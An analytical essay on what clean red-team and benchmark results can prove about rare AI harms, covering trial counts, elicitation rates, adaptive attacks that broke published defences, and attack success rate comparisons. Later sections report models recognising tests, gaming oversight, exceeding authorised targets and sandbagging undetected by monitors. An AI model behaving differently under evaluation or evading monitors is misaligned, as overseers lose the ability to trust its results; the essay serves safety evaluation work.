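Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result outweighs one observed failure when the riskier system's failure rate is above 0.13%, but this is easy to misread. If that rate is 1%, even a single failure is evidence for the safer system, because the riskier one should have failed about five times. A single failure favors the riskier system, but less strongly than a clean result favors the safer one, only when the riskier system's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

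A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the weakness exists, regardless of how it changes these odds. This proof may matter most for the worst harms.

A clean result is weak evidence about rare harms even if we compare the system with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often. It favours a system that never fails over one that fails 0.1% of the time by only 1.7 to 1.

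### Harms too rare to rule out by testing

For a clean result to favour the safer system by k to 1, testers need about

n = 2 ln(k) / p

independent trials, where p is the riskier system's failure rate and the safer system fails half as often. Odds of 10 to 1 take 458 trials when p is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Each time a harm becomes ten times rarer, the test must become ten times larger.

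Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect record over that many trials can't shift the odds by a factor of two. A tester who could run a million trials would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million, but 100,000 is a realistic order of magnitude for current practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, though many of those tasks may resemble one another.

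Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of the rates. If a danger does fall below it, developers can't certify that it is absent by running a larger test of the same kind, and they need another kind of evidence. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers can sometimes help by raising the rate that the test measures, but only if borderline answers are a good sign of the harm people care about.

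Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more data than putting an upper limit on a single model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 requests for each model. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A test that finds no failures can be good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but still be too small to detect most improvements between versions.

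Kaur works for APIsec, a security firm that may benefit if developers buy more testing, which is a reason to look closely at the recommendations. Anyone can check the derivation by hand, and its central result dates from 1983. But Kaur assumes the failure rates from sparse published estimates, so the formulas show what a test could prove at a given rate, not which rate a real model has.

### Testers who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

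A fixed list of requests is a crude opponent, and a skilled red team can learn much more from far fewer trials. Kaur extends the calculation to such teams with two elicitation rates. One, q₁, is the chance that a testing campaign finds harm in an unsafe system. The other, q₀, is the chance that the same campaign finds harm in a system whose risk is acceptable. This second chance need not be zero, since a good team may get some harmful output from a system that is safe enough to use. A clean campaign favours the safe system by a factor of

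(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

The first row below describes a hypothetical weak team, and the others use Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Finds harm in an unsafe system (q₁) | Finds harm in a safe system (q₀) | Likelihood ratio of a clean campaign | Belief that the system is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

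Three of these teams succeed against unsafe systems 90% of the time, yet a clean result is strong evidence of safety from one of them and worthless from another. The attack success rate on unsafe systems can't distinguish them because it leaves out q₀. The team with rates of 90% and 90% is like the debate critic who defeats true and false claims alike, so when it fails to break a system, it was probably unlucky.

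Five clean campaigns at 90% and 85% give a likelihood ratio of 7.6, which is less than the ratio from one clean campaign at 90% and 10%. A fixed test comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 requests to match that single campaign. Kaur's argument therefore supports improving red teams more than adding requests to a fixed test.

The trials also have to be counted correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed, without using anything learned in the first. Counting each message as a trial would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

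Developers seldom know either rate, but they can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers detect the ability. For tests of a model's safeguards, CSET similarly suggests always including an unguarded version of the model. However, an unguarded model is probably easier to break than a guarded one with a rare flaw, so success against it may overstate q₁.

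Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers must first find a system known to be safe enough. If they can at least put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula to get a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence from their clean result is.

### Requests, languages and tools that nobody tried

A test often has fewer independent trials than requests, because test writers produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of requests in a group and ρ is the within-group correlation. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 requests would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%.

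Published results don't always make clear what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports that the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640, which users would need because they receive individual answers.

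Test requests also differ from the ones people send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, so the tests could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

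A test of single requests may miss what happens in a long conversation or when a model can use software tools. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) studied this with five AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. They first gave each agent harmful tasks as single requests. Then two automated testers, one designed for agents and the other for chatbots, pursued the same tasks over conversations of up to ten turns. Each tester could try up to five strategies. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the harmful task the agent completed.

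| Agent | Single requests | Conversation, tester designed for agents | Conversation, tester designed for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 2.2 |

Anyone who had used only the chatbot tester might have thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost incapable of completing these tasks. That tester was badly specified because it was built for one kind of system and used on another. Some of the increase over single requests may come from extra tries, since the score counts the most harmful of up to five attempts. But both automated testers had the same number of tries, so the extra tries can't explain the large difference between them.

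The language of the test also matters. Talokar and colleagues repeated their tests in six languages besides English and found no consistent pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference. A clean result in English is therefore a poor guide to other languages. Earlier studies found chatbots easier to misuse in languages with little training data, but testers can't assume that trying the rarest language covers the worst case.

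Testers' time and expertise vary widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-team exercises. Testers recruited from the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. When such a team reports no failures in a harder area, it may be because hardly anyone looked there.

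Even experts have to choose between exploring one scenario thoroughly and covering many briefly, a trade-off described in *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner. Testers who study one type of cyberattack in depth learn nothing about the model's willingness to help with another. CSET adds that most exercises test a model on its own, although the finished product may connect it to other services. It also notes that a result can go out of date when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

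Red-teaming is still useful. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But none of the six led the developer to withhold the model, and developers followed no common standard for reporting what their testers had tried. That information matters most when testers find nothing, because readers then can't use a list of failures to work out where the testers looked.

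### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often present a clean result as an improvement over an older or competing model, citing a lower attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates in such comparisons often measure different quantities.

One study reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if the most promising answer was harmful. The older method got one answer per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The two figures therefore can't show which method was better.

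To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, unchanged, and sampled 50 answers to each from the small model Llama 2 7B. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the best method's success may have come from repeated attempts.

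A model that refuses every request once may comply with many of them if users can try again, so a red team that finds nothing needs to report how many times it tried each request.

The judge's errors can also make two systems with the same failure rate look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of each system's answers. If the judge tends to miss harmful answers from one system and raise false alarms about the other, the measured failure rates can be 46% and 60%. When a red team finds nothing, the main worry is that the judge missed failures. If the judge catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 clean trials doubles to about 1.1%.

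Some of the 160 requests may not be harmful either, such as the ordinary questions about dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not break it in two. The other seven were borderline. A model could get a clean result on such a test partly by refusing harmless questions.

Readers often can't check for these problems. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card didn't give the number of items in one test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper bound on that rate. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one measurement that included the exact numbers of failures and trials.

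### Defences that passed their authors' tests

In research on image classifiers, stronger attacks have often broken systems that passed earlier tests. These programs label pictures, and changes too small for people to see can make them choose the wrong label. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such changes, typically reporting that the attacks they tried mostly failed.

Defences usually failed when independent researchers re-tested them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures and defeated them all. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system. They defeated six completely and one partly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues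 (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

The usual attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine conference defences left these attacks without a useful gradient, so they found few failures. The errors were still there, and attackers who took the defence into account could find them.

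Athalye and colleagues covered every defence at the conference that met their criteria, so their count is a fair guide to that year's work. A reader who trusted all nine defences because they had passed their authors' tests would have been right about two. Both survivors used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered pictures. Surviving meant only that the attacks didn't refute the authors' claims, and the better of the two still labelled just 47% of the altered pictures correctly.

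The natural remedy was an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences, they defeated all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But the developers accepted the result in twelve cases and didn't reply in the other.

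A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Such an attack isn't adapted to the new defence, and it tests that defence no better than KataGo's old opponents tested the repaired program. Standard collections of attacks have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard collection succeeded 52% of the time against one defence, while an attack designed for that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

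The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, many of which had reported near-zero attack success. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to expose a weak test without inventing a stronger attack. The team altered the last part of a defended classifier to guarantee a flaw within the attacker's reach, then ran the defence's original test on it. A good test should find the planted flaw. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original test did not find it reliably enough to pass. Other researchers had already defeated nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues then defeated the other two.

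Planting a flaw is a practical way to estimate q₁, the chance of finding harm in an unsafe system. If a test misses planted flaws, its clean result on the original system is very weak evidence of safety. A test that catches them could still miss natural flaws, which may be harder to find. The method is also harder to apply to a language model than to an image classifier, because testers would have to plant a realistic dangerous behaviour instead of changing how the classifier sorts pictures.

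### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. A developer may object that such re-tests set an impossible standard, since real attackers have limited time, money and skill. The researchers explain that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing it takes to break them, and that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but they distinguish computation beyond any current technology from what a group of ordinary processors can do in a day.

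The reply is convincing when a developer claims that a defence prevents misuse. The claim that a defence only makes misuse slower and more expensive is weaker, and a test with a realistic budget can support it. The budget must then match the attackers the developer has in mind, because a limit that is realistic for a bored teenager is too low for a criminal group.

Cost per attacker can also mislead, because one person may pay to develop an attack that thousands then use for free. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a single method that works on a set share of the harmful requests in an area. The estimate assumes the attacker tries methods from a given pool one at a time, so someone with a better method could pay much less.

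Talokar and colleagues propose measuring effort until the first failure. Let D(s) be the share of test cases in which the tester has caused a failure by attempt s. Adding up D(s) over all the attempts allowed gives one number, which is higher when failures come early:

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

Suppose two models each fail in 60% of cases within ten attempts. The first model fails on the first attempt in all those cases, so its cumulative failure rate is 0.6 at every attempt, and the total over ten attempts is 6. The second fails only on the tenth attempt, so its total is 0.6. The ordinary success rate after ten attempts is the same for both.

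The method also avoids overstating clean results. If a model hasn't failed after ten attempts, Talokar and colleagues record that it lasted at least ten, as a medical study records that patients still alive at its end survived at least that long. This doesn't show whether the model would withstand an eleventh attempt. The result also depends on the tester's skill, but ten attempts by a beginner count the same as ten by an expert.

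Some measures of effort barely change the results. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to attacks that take more steps, but the setting used in its experiments gives every successful attack a score between 0.8 and 1. A model that resists until the last permitted step therefore looks only slightly better than one that fails immediately.

OpenAI used both fixed and adaptive tests on GPT-6 Astra. The fixed test replayed attacks generated against earlier GPT models, though half came from an attacker that had played no part in training Astra. In the adaptive test, attackers could respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports the result by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. This is a much better measure of how the model holds up against an attacker who keeps trying.

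A model that resists nearly every attack can still be at considerable risk from repeated attempts. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

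### Systems that recognise the test

These calculations all assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. This is becoming harder to defend, because recent models often recognise that they are being tested.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. A model with Sol's failure rate would have only about one chance in 700 of passing ten independent trials, so even a small test could show that something had changed.

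It is less clear what changed. Astra may stay within its limits everywhere, or only when a situation looks like a test. Both explanations predict a score of 0%, so the score does not favor either one. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The updated card distinguishes verbalized metagaming from oversight gaming. In verbalized metagaming, a model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines what the test was meant to measure. A model can therefore notice a test without undermining it, so a count of how often models mention being tested doesn't show how many results are wrong.

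Such counts can also be too low. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models (Anthropic, 2026). In a June 2026 system card, it added that its Mythos 5 model did not always mention this awareness. Researchers can instead look for signs of it in a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, this method suggested that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests.

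If we could learn nothing about ordinary behaviour from those 29%, 520 clean trials would shrink to about 369 useful ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to 0.81%. That loss would be modest if recognition were random, but the clearest spoken signs of recognition in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those designed to look like tests, so the lost trials may be the ones that matter most for rare and serious harms.

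Recognition can weaken a skilled red team's result even more. The team that finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones would succeed only 45% of the time against an unsafe system that recognises half of the campaigns and behaves well in them. A clean campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 9. The developer wouldn't notice the loss if the model used to estimate q₁ had not recognised the tests.

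OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The researchers had instructed it to evade them, so the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do this on its own. Still, a monitor's failure to flag deliberate underperformance is weak evidence that there was none. Astra's written reasoning was also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so finding nothing incriminating there is less reassuring.

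Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI notes in its work on metagaming that a model may identify a test but misjudge what it rewards. The model might then carry out a dangerous instruction because it takes the goal to be obedience. Some failures, as well as some clean results, may therefore be artifacts of the test.

Running more trials of the same kind won't solve the problem, because a model that recognises one scenario will probably recognise its variants. Anthropic faced this in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often said it was being evaluated during three sets of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that it would not report full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations.
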